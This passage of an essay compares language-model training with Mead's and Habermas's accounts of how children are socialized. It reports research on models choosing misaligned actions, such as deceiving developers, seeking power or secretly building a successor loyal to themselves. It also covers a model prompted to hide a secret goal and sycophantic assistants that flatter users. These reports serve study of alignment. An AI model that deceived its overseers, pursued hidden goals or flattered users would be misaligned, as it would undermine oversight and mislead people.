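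Shanahan and colleagues call this role-play, and compare the model to a performer in improvised theatre. The model starts with a range of characters who would all fit the text so far, rather than one scripted part, and each new sentence rules some of them out. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person playing the game picks an object and answers questions about it. A chatbot may answer without having picked one, making each answer fit its earlier answers, and when the player gives up it names some object that fits them all. If the player regenerates that last answer, the chatbot may name a different object.

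This affects the claim to sincerity. If Lena says she is thinking of the digger, she can be honest or dishonest about it. With the chatbot, there may be no fact about which object it had in mind. Shanahan and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could easily change this by having the program write the object down in a hidden note. Many chatbots now write out hidden reasoning before they reply, but that is an addition to the base model, and the note is also text.

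On this account, the model has no real opinions behind its characters. Shanahan and colleagues write that the base model has no "true authentic voice", so a user who provokes a chatbot into making threats has found another character rather than a true speaker behind the polite one. Shanahan and colleagues limit the claim to base models and say it is unclear how later training affects it. Marks and colleagues extend the account to finished assistants. In their view, fine-tuning selects and refines one of the characters the model learned in pretraining. They are unsure how complete this explanation is, and mention the rival view that the model has aims of its own and plays the assistant to serve them.

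### A generalized other with no "me"

Role-play in this sense looks like what Mead called play, but it isn't his role-taking. A base model can write both the shopkeeper's part and the customer's, and what it writes as the shopkeeper affects what it then writes as the customer. Like Lena, it can switch from the shop to a horse at any moment.

The comparison with the generalized other is more appealing because Mead's widest version included everyone who can communicate. A model trained on a large part of what people have written has learned what bakers expect of their staff, what debtors expect of creditors, and what children say about taking turns. If having a generalized other meant having a store of expectations, the model's would be larger than any person's, because it draws on more people than anyone grows up among.

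A base model's store of expectations is organized differently, however. Mead's fielder can combine his teammates' expectations because the team has a common aim. A base model has learned the expectations of both the gang and the police, and it uses whichever set fits the text. It doesn't need to reconcile them, because no single agent has to satisfy both.

For Mead, moreover, the expectations a person takes on must be ones that others hold of that person. A woman who has listened to baseball on the radio for forty years can predict where the fielder will throw, and perhaps say what each of his teammates wants him to do. But nobody is waiting for her to throw, and no runner scores if she predicts wrongly. She knows the expectations that make up the fielder's "me" without having that "me" herself. A base model is in the same position with respect to every social activity in its training text,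 and unlike her, it has no role of its own in which people expect things of it.

Without a "me" there is also no "I" in Mead's sense, since the "I" is a person's response to the expectations that make up the "me". A base model's output can be unpredictable, because the program picks each token partly at random, but unpredictability alone does not make the output a response to expectations.

A base model uses the word "I" correctly. Shanahan and colleagues attribute this to its training text, which is full of characters, nearly all human, who refer to themselves. Traces of this human self-reference remain in finished assistants. Marks and colleagues report that Claude referred to "our ancestors" when explaining why humans crave sugar, and that a Claude model running a vending business told a customer it would deliver in person, wearing a navy blue blazer.

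One could object that the woman by the radio needs very little to become a player. If she were put on the field as the catcher, she would know what to do from forty years of listening. Perhaps a base model likewise only needs to be told which character it is. This is a reasonable point about competence, but it doesn't settle whether she would care if she dropped the ball.

### Text about AI systems

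Some of the training text is about AI systems, and the model is one itself. This text includes research papers, news reports and stories such as *The Terminator*, in which machines turn on people to protect themselves. Shanahan and colleagues warned in 2023 that a model might play the familiar role of such a machine when a conversation suggested it.

When Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about not revealing a secret goal, the model continued that the goal was making paperclips. Writers on AI risk have long used the example of a machine whose only goal is making paperclips, and nothing in the model's later training seems likely to have taught it that aim. Marks and colleagues also describe a 2023 experiment in which Berglund and others trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The training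 included no examples of Pangolin doing so, but when the researchers told the model to respond as Pangolin, it responded in German.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the effect of such text by varying it in pretraining. They compared four models with 6.9 billion weights, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One model received ordinary text. For another, they removed documents about AI with a filter that flagged about 9% of the data. The other two received ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced temptations. The AI systems gave in to them in one model's documents and resisted them in the other's. The documents included news articles, lectures and science fiction, and explained why the AI had rejected the alternative.

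The researchers then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between two actions in 4,174 situations. In one, the assistant is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the assistant's own goals. The researchers had written the artificial documents to match about two thirds of the situations, and held back the rest to test whether any effect carried over to them. The figures give the percentage of choices that were misaligned, meaning that the AI acted against its developers' intentions, for instance by deceiving them or seeking power.

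| Text about AI in pretraining | Situations matched by the documents | Situations held back |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The documents about good behaviour had a large effect, including in situations they didn't cover. The evidence that documents about bad behaviour had an effect is much weaker. Guessing between two options would give 50%, so neither 45% nor 51% shows much of a tendency, and the extra documents made no difference in the held-out situations. After identical fine-tuning, the model trained on documents about good behaviour still made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary one, 9% against 34% when the models were also prompted to behave well. The model trained on documents about bad behaviour also made fewer than the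 ordinary one. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their models are small, that they lacked the resources to repeat the training runs, and that choosing between two descriptions is a simple test.

These results complicate the comparison with Mead, because here the text contains expectations that later apply to the model. Suppose Lena overhears her grandparents say that girls in this family always share. They weren't talking to her, but she knows she is one of the girls, so the remark can become part of her "me". The sentence telling the base model that it is an AI assistant connects it to the expectations in the text, just as knowing she is one of the girls connects Lena to the remark.

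Lena also knows that her grandparents will be disappointed if she doesn't share. Nothing in pretraining corresponds to this. Tice and colleagues describe their questions as measuring how a model predicts that an "AI assistant" persona will behave. If the prompt had introduced a pirate, the model would have drawn on text about pirates. So the expectations are about one character among many. But developers usually build their product out of that character, and by then the model has already learned what to expect of it.

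### Pretraining and the six conditions

For each developmental condition, there is a difference between what the training text describes and what happens to the model.

| Condition | In the text | In the model's pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Being answered | People answer each other on almost every page | Nobody responds to what the model predicts |
| Exchanging roles | Both sides of a quarrel speak | The model predicts both sides and is on neither |
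| Taking yes/no positions | People object and defend themselves | The model can't reject the text |
| Moving from sanctions to reasons | Adults threaten, and also explain | The procedure changes the weights and gives no reasons |
| Depending on recognition | People are proud, ashamed or lonely | The model has nobody's regard to lose |
| Having a continuing life history | People remember, promise and apologize | The weights change, but the model has done nothing it could answer for |

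Models learn a great deal from descriptions of the three conditions that mainly explain competence. Base models write fluently although nobody has ever answered them, so a learner can acquire grammar without being answered. A learner who hears as little language as a child does may still need answers. Models have learned to produce plausible objections and replies by training on both sides of quarrels, and some can keep track of what each party knows, though less reliably than people.

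Descriptions are less able to supply the conditions that are supposed to explain why a competent person cares about using that competence honestly. A model can learn from novels how shame affects people and predict accurately when a character will blush. On Habermas's account, Lena's own shame depends on her need for the regard of people who may withhold it, and she could not acquire that need by reading about it. The experiment with documents about well-behaved AI, however, gives some reason to doubt that a speaker must have such a need to deal honestly with others.

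A continuing life history is the condition that least resembles anything in pretraining. The weights do carry traces of earlier text, as Lena carries traces of her first years. But if the transcript of the quarrel occurs twice in the data, the model trains on it twice, and the second time nobody can remind it that it once predicted Lena would say "found".

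## What fine-tuning with human feedback adds

A base model can write any part in a conversation. Fine-tuning first trains it to write the assistant's part, then trains it on judgments of its responses. These judgments are the closest equivalent in its training to an adult telling Lena that her reason isn't good enough.

### One part in the conversation

Developers begin with supervised fine-tuning. They collect sample conversations in which a hired writer or another model has written good assistant replies, and train the base model on them with the same next-token loss as in pretraining. But they usually count the loss only on the assistant's turns, so the model uses the user's words as context but isn't trained to produce them.

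If developers used the nursery transcript in this way, with the adult as the assistant, training would make only the adult's words more probable, and no longer Lena's excuse. The excuse would still influence the model's prediction of the adult's answer. After training on many thousands of such conversations, the model produces the assistant's replies instead of continuing with an article on toddlers.

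Fine-tuning gives the model a role to speak from, which a base model lacks. Pretraining covered both sides of conversations, including quarrels, but fine-tuning gives the model practice only as the one who helps. The model keeps some ability to take the other side, since developers can prompt it to play a user.

The model learns to produce replies like the sample, which someone else wrote. The replies it would have produced itself do not yet affect its training.

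### Scores for the model's own answers

Suppose Lena, now seventeen and working at the bakery, calls a colleague selfish in front of customers because he won't swap shifts, then asks a chatbot whether she was right. The model writes two answers. Answer A tells her she was right to stand up for herself. Answer B says he may have had a reason and she could have asked him in private. A rater reads both and marks the one they think is better.

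Developers collect many such comparisons and train a reward model on them. It gives each answer a score, and the difference between two scores determines how likely raters are to prefer one answer to the other:

probability that raters prefer A = σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

If answer A scores 1.2 and answer B scores 0.4, the predicted probability that a rater chooses A is σ(0.8), or 0.69. If the rater chose A, training moves the scores slightly further apart, and if the rater chose B, it moves them closer together. If 69 raters in every hundred choose A, the scores settle 0.8 apart. Only the difference matters, so scores of 11.2 and 10.4 would give the same probability. A score therefore shows how an answer compares with other answers to the same question, not whether it is good.

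In the next step, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more probable. Developers subtract a penalty from the score if the model drifts too far from the earlier model. Without this penalty, training could push the model towards odd texts that the reward model mistakenly scores highly because they are unlike anything in its training data.

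Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out what this procedure would produce if it worked perfectly:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

Here β measures how strongly training favors high scores relative to the penalty. Suppose the model at first wrote answer A 30% of the time and answer B 70%. Training would raise A to 49% with a β of 1, and to 83% with a β of 3. With a still higher β, the model would write A nearly always, even though 31 in 100 raters did not prefer it. A model that starts out nearly certain changes less. If it had written A only 1% of the time, a β of 1 would raise A to only about 2%.

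Direct preference optimization, a common alternative, does not use a separate reward model. It adjusts the weights so that the preferred answer in each pair becomes more probable relative to the rejected one than it was before this stage. Developers often use pairs they collected earlier from other models, in which case the model is again learning from judgments of text it did not produce.

### A judge who cannot be answered

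In reinforcement learning, unlike in pretraining, the model generates its own text, and training updates its weights based on how that text is rated.

Unlike Tom, the rater is usually a judge and not the person addressed. Someone paid to compare answers about Lena's colleague has never met either of them and won't have to work with them on Saturday. The rater also seldom gives a reason for a ranking. Raters may reject an answer because it is false, rude or too long, and the ranking looks the same in each case. Habermas's hearer disputes a particular validity claim, but a ranking doesn't identify one. Some developers collect separate ratings for accuracy or safety, which helps with truth and perhaps with rightness. It does little for sincerity, which is tested by what the speaker does later.

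The model also cannot reply to the rater, so if the rater has misread the question, the mistaken ranking is used to train the reward model like any other. In the terms of the argument about rules, the feedback draws on a great deal of knowledge but still only shoves the model toward certain responses.

Chai (2026), in *Alignment as Institutional Design*, compares this training to keeping order in a city with policemen but no institutions, and writes that the system "has no internal reason to behave well". The essay offers an argument but no experiment, and the argument is hasty. Four-year-old Lena also gave the digger back because an adult made her. On Habermas's account, moral development starts with correction from outside, so the presence of such correction in training proves little. The question is whether anything in training leads the model from responding to sanctions to responding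 to reasons.

*Possibilities and challenges in the moral growth of large language models* (2025) makes a similar point by drawing on John Dewey, Mead's friend and colleague, who described moral development as moving from impulse to habit to character. It reports that successive GPT models improved at moral judgment and credits human feedback for the improvement, but concludes that they did not reach character, possibly because they lack self-consciousness. Mead would have agreed that a self is needed, but would have asked what kind of interaction could produce one.

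### Feedback from written principles

Some developers have added reasons to the process. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a list of written principles. The model answered harmful requests, criticized each answer using one of the principles, and rewrote it. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the rewritten answers. Later, a model compared pairs of answers using the principles, and its choices replaced human judgments about harm. People still judged which answers were helpful.

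The criticism in the first stage is a reason in the ordinary sense, for example, that the answer would help somebody break into a house. But the researchers trained on the rewritten answer and left the criticism out, and the reward model received only the choice from each comparison. OpenAI's later method, "deliberative alignment", trains a model to write out how a policy applies to a request before answering it, so the model learns to produce the words of the reason as well as the answer.

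In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models. The earlier one was mostly a list of separate principles, while the new one is addressed to Claude and explains the reasons for what Anthropic wants, much as an adult might explain a request to a child instead of giving an order. It relies more on judgment than on rules, apart from a few absolute prohibitions. Anthropic uses it to produce training material, including conversations where the constitution might be relevant and rankings of possible answers. But an explanation in a training document is still text to predict, and a model could predict it equally well whether it acted on the reasons or had only learned to predict what Anthropic would say.

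Anthropic's character training, which it described in 2024, involves even less contact with other people. Researchers write a list of traits, such as curiosity or open-mindedness. Claude writes messages that a user might send relating to a trait, writes several answers to each message, and ranks the answers by how well they fit the trait. Anthropic trains a preference model on these rankings and uses it to train Claude. Claude plays the user, the speaker and the judge, much as Lena did when she played shop by herself. But Lena took her roles from people who had talked to her, whereas Claude takes its traits from a list and its roles from its training text. Researchers check how each trait changes the model's behaviour and adjust the list, but they don't take part in the conversations.

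### How much people still take part

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) calls reinforcement learning from human feedback arguably the most common approach to aligning AI. The model has less contact with people than the name suggests. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose approach others followed, about 40 contractors wrote sample answers and ranked outputs. During the reinforcement learning itself, a program called a reward model scored the outputs, as in every system that uses one.

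Developers have since replaced much of the remaining human work. Zephyr's developers trained the open model on conversations generated by ChatGPT and preferences supplied by GPT-4. DeepSeek's developers created DeepSeek-R1-Zero, released in January 2025, by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, using automatic checks on mathematics and code and no human ratings. They did use reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness in the finished R1.

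The companies behind the leading models don't publish what share of the training feedback comes from people, but a current assistant has probably received most of its corrections from programs. People still write the principles, choose the tasks, hire and instruct the raters, and check samples of the result. The comparison with upbringing therefore has to allow for people teaching the model mostly by designing its training rather than by correcting it themselves.

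### Questions that assistants don't ask

People in conversation keep checking that they understand each other. They ask what the other person meant, ask to hear more, or say "I see". Researchers call this grounding, and it is a small, measurable part of reaching understanding.

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, took 100 conversations each from collections of emotional support, English lessons, and attempts to persuade someone to give to charity. They gave GPT-3.5 the conversation up to each turn by the supporter, teacher or persuader and had it write that turn. GPT-4 then labelled grounding acts, such as follow-up questions, in both versions. The model's turns were on average 77.5% less likely to contain one than the human turns. In the support conversations, people asked a follow-up question in 28% of their turns and the model in 11%.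 People asked what the other person had meant in 3% of turns, and the model never did.

To find the cause, the researchers fine-tuned an open model, Mistral 7B, and saved ten versions during each stage. Supervised fine-tuning didn't change how closely the placement of the model's grounding acts matched people's. Direct preference optimization made the match steadily worse. In the preference data, 13.8% of the preferred answers contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. That dataset was synthetic, so it doesn't show that people dislike questions. However, the match also fell by about 40% in models trained on human preferences.

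Timing suffered more than quantity. After preference training, the Mistral model asked fewer follow-up questions but gave more acknowledgments. Telling GPT-3.5 to ask questions raised its follow-ups from 11% to 42% of turns, well above the human rate, but hardly improved their timing.

Those models are now outdated. A second study, *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025), looked at real use by having a model label the turns in logs from ChatGPT and Bing Chat users. Users sought or gave clarification in 6% of their turns and assistants in 2%, and users followed up about 16 times as often as assistants. In a comparison set where people played the assistant, users clarified in 3% of their turns and assistants in 2%, and users followed up only 1.7 times as often. Part of the gap comes from the situation, because the tasks differed and somebody who wants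 help has more to ask for. An assistant also doesn't need to find out which meaning of a question the user had in mind if it covers all of them, and the AI assistants gave more than the user had asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the people who played the assistant.

The researchers then built a test from 1,740 real prompts, some of which called for a question before an answer. Models up to OpenAI's o3-mini averaged 23%, below the 33% expected from guessing. They nearly always succeeded when no question was needed, but only about 2% of the time when one was. The researchers took the right responses from a program that forecast the user's next reaction only somewhat better than chance, which weakens the test. Still, using the forecasts to decide whether a small Llama model should ask a question raised its score to 54%. This is close to a mechanical version of what Mead described,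 since a forecast of the user's response guides what the model does.

Newer assistants ask questions more often, but people may then check the answers less carefully. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a lock or renting a flat. For half of them, the assistant asked two questions about their preferences before it answered. Two of the three answers each person received broke a stated requirement, for example by proposing delivery in two weeks when the lock had to be in place within one. People who had been asked questions felt better understood than the others did. They spent 55 seconds reading an answer, compared with 81 for the others, and accepted 52% of the faulty answers, compared with 39%. They were also more likely to accept a faulty answer when the mistake concerned something the assistant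 had asked about.

People had better grounds for accepting the answers that followed questions, because those answers fitted their preferences and the others did so only by luck. But the faults in both were equally serious. When an adult asks Lena what she meant, the question is evidence that the adult is trying to understand, because adults seldom ask otherwise. A developer can train a model to ask questions whether or not users' replies improve its grasp of the request, and users then conclude that the model is trying to understand them.

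### Training on whole conversations

Raters who compare single answers have a reason to mark down a clarifying question, because it hasn't yet helped the user. Some researchers therefore score whole conversations. In *STaR-GATE* (2024), Andukuri and colleagues had one model question a second model, which played a user with hidden preferences, and trained the first on the questions that led to good answers. In *CollabLLM* (2025), Wu and colleagues estimated the value of each reply by simulating the rest of the conversation and judging how well it ended. In a trial with 201 people, users of the resulting model were more satisfied and finished about 10% sooner than users of the baselines.

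This is closer to how children learn through conversation, because a reply is now scored by what the user does with it. However, the simulated user is a model that can write confused or impatient messages but has nothing to lose from a misunderstanding.

Developers can also train a model on the reactions of real users, which makes the person addressed the judge. This seems to fill one of the gaps, but it can also teach the model to flatter users. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that praised users so extravagantly that the company began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check.

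### Learning to please

Researchers call a model sycophantic if it affirms what users think or do when it shouldn't. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Readers of a Reddit forum had judged the writers of 2,000 posts to be in the wrong, but the models on average took the writer's side in 51% of cases. The Decoder gives the example of someone who had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human answer was that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up commendable and the lack of bins unfortunate.

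Cheng and colleagues also had 800 people discuss a quarrel from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a more critical model. After eight turns, people in the sycophantic group were about 25% more convinced that they had been right and about 10% less willing to apologize or make amends. They also trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. GPT-4o and the other models tested are no longer current, but people presumably still like being agreed with, so any training based on their approval pushes models toward sycophancy.

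Feedback can increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on which replies receive higher scores. Shapira and colleagues tested their analysis on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, and the corrections scored higher on the rest. When the researchers took the highest-scoring of several replies, agreement became more common on the first group of questions and less common on the second.

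Pretraining also contributes to sycophancy. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Perez and colleagues found early on that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites recent work that separates deferring to an opinion in the prompt from abandoning a correct answer when the user only challenges it. Abandoning correct answers was largely absent from the base models but present after later training. This may be because a base model has no position of its own in the conversation to abandon. Researchers still dispute the causes, and *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) follows three kinds of sycophancy through the stages of training to find where each emerges.

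Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but have not tested, that the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers, because raters may favour answers that match their own beliefs. If so, having users rate the answers they receive, instead of detached judges, makes sycophancy worse. This fits what happened at OpenAI, and it is a problem for anyone who hopes to socialize models just by letting users respond to them.

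Lena's case suggests why being answered helped her. When she took the digger, Tom was there to object. In the conversation about the bakery, Lena alone asks the question, reads the answer and presses the button. The colleague she insulted, who has the best reason to object to answer A, never sees it.

### Is pleasing a kind of role-taking?

A sycophantic answer looks like the result of rather good role-taking in Mead's sense, since it suits the reaction Lena is likely to have.

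However, the anticipation may have happened only during training. The reward model estimated how people would react, and training made the answers with favorable estimates more probable. The finished model could then agree with Lena because training reinforced agreement, much as Mead's sparrow sings like the canary because the notes that matched got extra practice. But models do track what people believe to some extent, and a model might use that ability to compose a flattering reply. The reply alone doesn't show which happened.

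Pleasing people can involve taking their role, as a human flatterer does by skillfully anticipating their reactions. Even if the model anticipates Lena's reaction in this way, answer A doesn't take the colleague's role. The 2025 preprint of Cheng's study, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, reports that sycophantic replies were significantly less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or to consider that person's point of view. In Mead's terms, such a reply is still play rather than the game, because it takes account of only one partner.

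Habermas's correction to Mead, that Lena must also anticipate being told she is wrong, applies here too. Training on approval rewards the model equally whether it gains the user's approval through flattery or good reasons. The objective therefore has the form of strategic action, even if the model has no aims of its own. If sycophancy involves role-taking, that role-taking includes anticipating one person's displeasure but not anyone's objection that the answer is wrong.

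These differences don't cleanly separate models from people, because sycophancy can result from an upbringing as well as from the lack of one. The girl whose family praises her for giving way to boys also learns to please, even though she has people who answer her and ask her for reasons.

### Conversation that doesn't train

Suppose Lena replies that her colleague's mother was in hospital, and that the chatbot should have asked. The chatbot apologizes and tells her she owes her colleague an apology too. It imitates fairly well a speaker who accepts an objection for a reason, and the objection changes its answer within that conversation. But the weights don't change, so the next person who asks about a selfish colleague gets answer A again.

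The repair often fails even within the conversation. In the ChatGPT logs that Shaikh and colleagues studied, 12% of users' opening messages corrected or restated something, and after one such message the next had a 30% chance of doing the same.

A child learns from a quarrel while taking part in it. When Tom objects, Lena has to answer him, and dealing with his objection changes how she will act next week. A model can reply to a user's objection, but the exchange doesn't change its weights. Those change during training, in response to scores that the model doesn't reply to. Developers may later train on the logged conversation, but by then the user who objected has gone, and the developers choose how to interpret what was said.

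Memory features narrow the gap but don't close it. Tomašev and colleagues describe assistants that use stored notes and past conversations to keep updating their estimate of a user's values. In their mathematical model, that estimate is a running average of the user's past values, and an assistant that follows it too closely can hold the user back when circumstances change. Such an assistant uses what it remembers about Lena to follow her values, whereas Tom's memory of the digger is useful to her because he can hold her to what she did when she would rather forget it.

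### The six conditions after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning mainly adds a response to the model's own writing, which pretraining never provided. However, that response usually comes from a program that estimates what a detached judge would prefer, and when it comes from the person the model is addressing, it may teach flattery. Timely responses helped babies babble more like their mothers, but a mother who says a word back is replying to the babble rather than scoring it as the program does.

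Exchanging roles becomes rarer because fine-tuning trains the model only in the assistant's role. Simulated conversations could restore it if developers trained the same model in both roles and made both affect the outcome. An assistant can take yes/no positions within a conversation by raising objections and answering them, but during training only whoever gives the feedback takes such positions.

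Written principles are the most promising development for moving training from sanctions to reasons. A model trained to work through a reason before answering does more than one trained only on rankings. But training still changes the weights according to a score, whether or not the reason was good. Whether a model could contest the reasons it is given is a further question.

A high score changes a model's weights in the same way whether the model got it by flattery or by an honest answer. This makes reward different from recognition, although the two can look alike because the model's future depends on approval. Lena can't take Tom's praise as recognition if she got it by threatening him, because she knows why he gave it.

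Character training gives a model stable traits, which can be mistaken for a continuing life history. The assistant that comforts Lena today will probably be just as patient tomorrow. But the bad advice she got will be part of its history only if the text includes a note about it.

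## Training methods modelled on upbringing

Ordinary training leaves a model without a past of its own and without anyone it has to answer to. Several groups of researchers have tried to supply what is missing, and most compare their method with the way children grow up. One method is only a proposal so far, another exists mainly as mathematics, and the others have been tested in experiments, mostly with small models.

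### A childhood in the training text

In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) propose using existing language models to rewrite pretraining text as the experience of a single "I". They think fine-tuning adds values too late, after the model has acquired its abilities. In the rewritten text, a sentence in which the "I" sits down to read *Moby Dick* would come before the novel. Facts about forestry might come from a kind grandfather, who would also explain why people should look after a wood. The material would progress from simple definitions of honesty to historical cases of corruption, and then to hard dilemmas in journalism and medicine.

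They hope that if all the model's knowledge comes through the same "I", it will be hard to separate from the values that come with it. The "I" is meant to give the model something like a continuing life history. Scripted dialogues, in which it is a student, friend or relative, are meant to give it the experience of being answered and of holding different roles.

Aydin and colleagues report no experiment. The best evidence for their proposal is the study by Tice and colleagues, in which pretraining on stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced misaligned choices even after fine-tuning. But that pretraining wasn't modelled on a child's upbringing, so the study supports only the part of the proposal about introducing values early.

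Another difficulty is that the proposal gives the model scripts to predict, even though its premise is that people acquire trust and empathy by taking part in interactions, not by watching them. In one sample, the grandfather says that if you are kind to others they will be kind to you, and the "I" replies that this makes sense. The model can't disagree, although the claim is open to question because some children don't return kindness. Kindness in return for kindness is also only stage 2 on Kohlberg's scale.

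The life history would be fictional too. If the "I" in it promises its grandfather something, there is no grandfather to remind the model of the promise. A model trained on such a past might also be more likely to describe itself as a person, as the Claude model did when it promised to deliver goods while wearing a blazer.

Aydin and colleagues discuss other drawbacks. A model with built-in values would be harder to adapt to different products, though they question the worth of any product that a cunning prompt can subvert. The values would also come from the models that do the rewriting, which acquired theirs through the fine-tuning that Aydin and colleagues criticize. They answer that these models behave well when nobody is trying to trick them. That may be true, but the new model would then hold the same values more firmly rather than hold better ones.

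### Scripted peers

An earlier project, *The SocialAI School* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2023), put the learner into an interaction instead of describing one to it. The learner is an agent that moves around small grid worlds and meets scripted peers. The project drew on Tomasello and on the American psychologist Jerome Bruner, who had described how adults repeat simple routines with a child, gradually helping less and demanding more. Bruner called this gradual reduction in help "scaffolding".

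The experiments trained the agents by reinforcement learning and tested whether they could follow a pointing gesture, whether scaffolding helped them, and whether an agent that had learned one role in a joint task could then take the other. The last test is the most direct attempt at exchanging roles among the methods described here. The agents mastered the environments they trained in but failed to generalize social cues to new environments.

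Kovač and colleagues argue that peers are more than complicated objects because they have moods, knowledge and intentions, and can reciprocate. The scripted peers in their work only simulate these qualities, and the researchers call the scripts a first step. The scripts may partly explain the failure. If a peer always points to the right box, an agent can treat the peer as a signpost and never learn that pointing is a way for one person to show another something.

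### A teacher that corrects the learner

BabyLM is a yearly competition to train language models on a child-sized amount of text, at most 100 million words. In 2025 the organizers added an interaction track, in which a larger "teacher" model could respond to what the learner wrote. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes the example system the organizers gave participants. The learner was a small model with the GPT-2 design, and the teacher was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights.

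The organizers divided the training text into 20 portions and ran this loop once for each portion:

1. Cut the portion into passages of 512 tokens, and give the learner the first 256 tokens of each.
2. Have the learner write its own continuation.
3. Have the teacher revise the continuation to make it grammatical, coherent and relevant to the opening.
4. Train the learner on the opening and the revision together, with the usual next-token loss, for seven passes.
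5. Train the learner for two more passes to prefer the revision to its own continuation.

The fifth step uses a relative of direct preference optimization called SimPO:

loss = −log σ(β × (average log-probability of the revision − average log-probability of the learner's version) − γ)

The averages are per token, so a long answer has no disadvantage. The organizers set β to 2 and γ to 1. For example, the opening might end with "Lena took the digger because", the learner might write "she want dig it", and the teacher might change this to "she wanted to dig". At first the learner assigns a higher probability to its own version, with an average of −1.5 against −2.0 for the revision. The expression inside σ is then 2 × (−0.5) − 1 = −2, and the loss is 2.13. If training moves the average to −2.4 for the learner's version and −1.4 for the revision, the expression becomes 2 × 1 − 1 = 1, and the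 loss falls to 0.31.

The learner could also lower this loss by making both versions less probable, as long as the probability of its own version fell further than that of the revision. The organizers therefore added a fifth of the ordinary next-token loss on the revision, which keeps the revision probable.

This loop targets the condition of being answered, since the teacher responds to what this particular learner wrote. A revision is closer to Tom's objection than a score is, because it contains the better wording. But the learner can't object if the teacher has misunderstood it. There may also be little to misunderstand, since the learner was continuing a film subtitle or a page of a children's book, not telling the teacher anything.

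Some entries in the interaction track beat the example system, and the winner used reinforcement learning. However, scores were generally higher in the main track, where models learned from text alone. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) announced that they were dropping the interaction track because it had attracted too few entries and none had outperformed the main-track models. Participants in 2026 may still use a teacher, but its words count towards the learner's word limit. They are due to present their results at a workshop in Budapest in late October.

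Some learners in the competition produced hate speech, which made longer exchanges with a teacher difficult. The cause seems to have been the supposedly child-friendly training text, and the organizers have since released a cleaner version.

In *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025) trained a model only on conversation, using 10 million words of talk between children and their caregivers. They tested whether the model gave a higher probability to the child's real reply than to a random line from another conversation. The model did so 64.3% of the time, compared with 58.1% for a standard model and 50% for guessing. Direct preference optimization on similar pairs raised the figure to 68.4%. But on a standard test of grammar, the model scored 56%, compared with 72% for the standard model.

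Padovani and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with four rewards, such as how closely a reply resembled one that a larger model had written for a child. All four made the model slightly worse at recognizing the real reply. The model trained on thousands of conversations, but no version had the caregiver respond to what the model had said.

An experiment by Stöpler and others, which Padovani and colleagues describe, rewarded a model for being understood. The model summarized a passage, and a second model had to answer a question using only the summary. The first model earned a reward if the answer was right. This changed how it wrote but did not improve its scores on tests of language.

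### Rewards based on real caregivers

Adults rarely correct a small child's grammar outright, but their reactions may give the child hints. Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026), in *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*, tested four kinds of reaction separately, which nobody could ethically do with children. For each kind, they trained a reward model on transcripts of real conversations to estimate how an adult would react to a child's sentence. They then pretrained small language models on what adults say to children and rewarded them for producing sentences predicted to get the favourable reaction.

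The figures show the estimated change in the probability that a sentence was grammatical, in percentage points, compared with pretraining alone.

| Reaction rewarded | Example | After 1 million words of pretraining | After 10 million words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reusing the child's sentence pattern | "I eat" gets "Mommy eats too" | +7.7 | +6.0 |
| Showing that the child was understood | "Okay" and not "what?" | +3.3 | +2.4 |
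| Responding warmly | "That's amazing!" | −3.8 | −3.1 |
| Keeping to the child's topic | A child talks about a dog and the adult does too | −9.2 | −6.1 |

All of these changes were statistically significant except the change of 2.4. Reusing the child's pattern probably works because adults more readily repeat correct patterns. Warmth made the models' sentences longer but less grammatical. This is no criticism of warm parents, because they don't use warmth to grade a child's grammar.

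Liu and colleagues suggest that using topic-keeping as a reward did harm because adults often keep to the topic when they reword a child's mistake. If Lena says "Tom taked it" and an adult answers "Yes, Tom took it", the adult has kept to the topic, so the reward model may score Lena's sentence highly despite the mistake. Lena can learn from hearing "took", but the model receives only the score.

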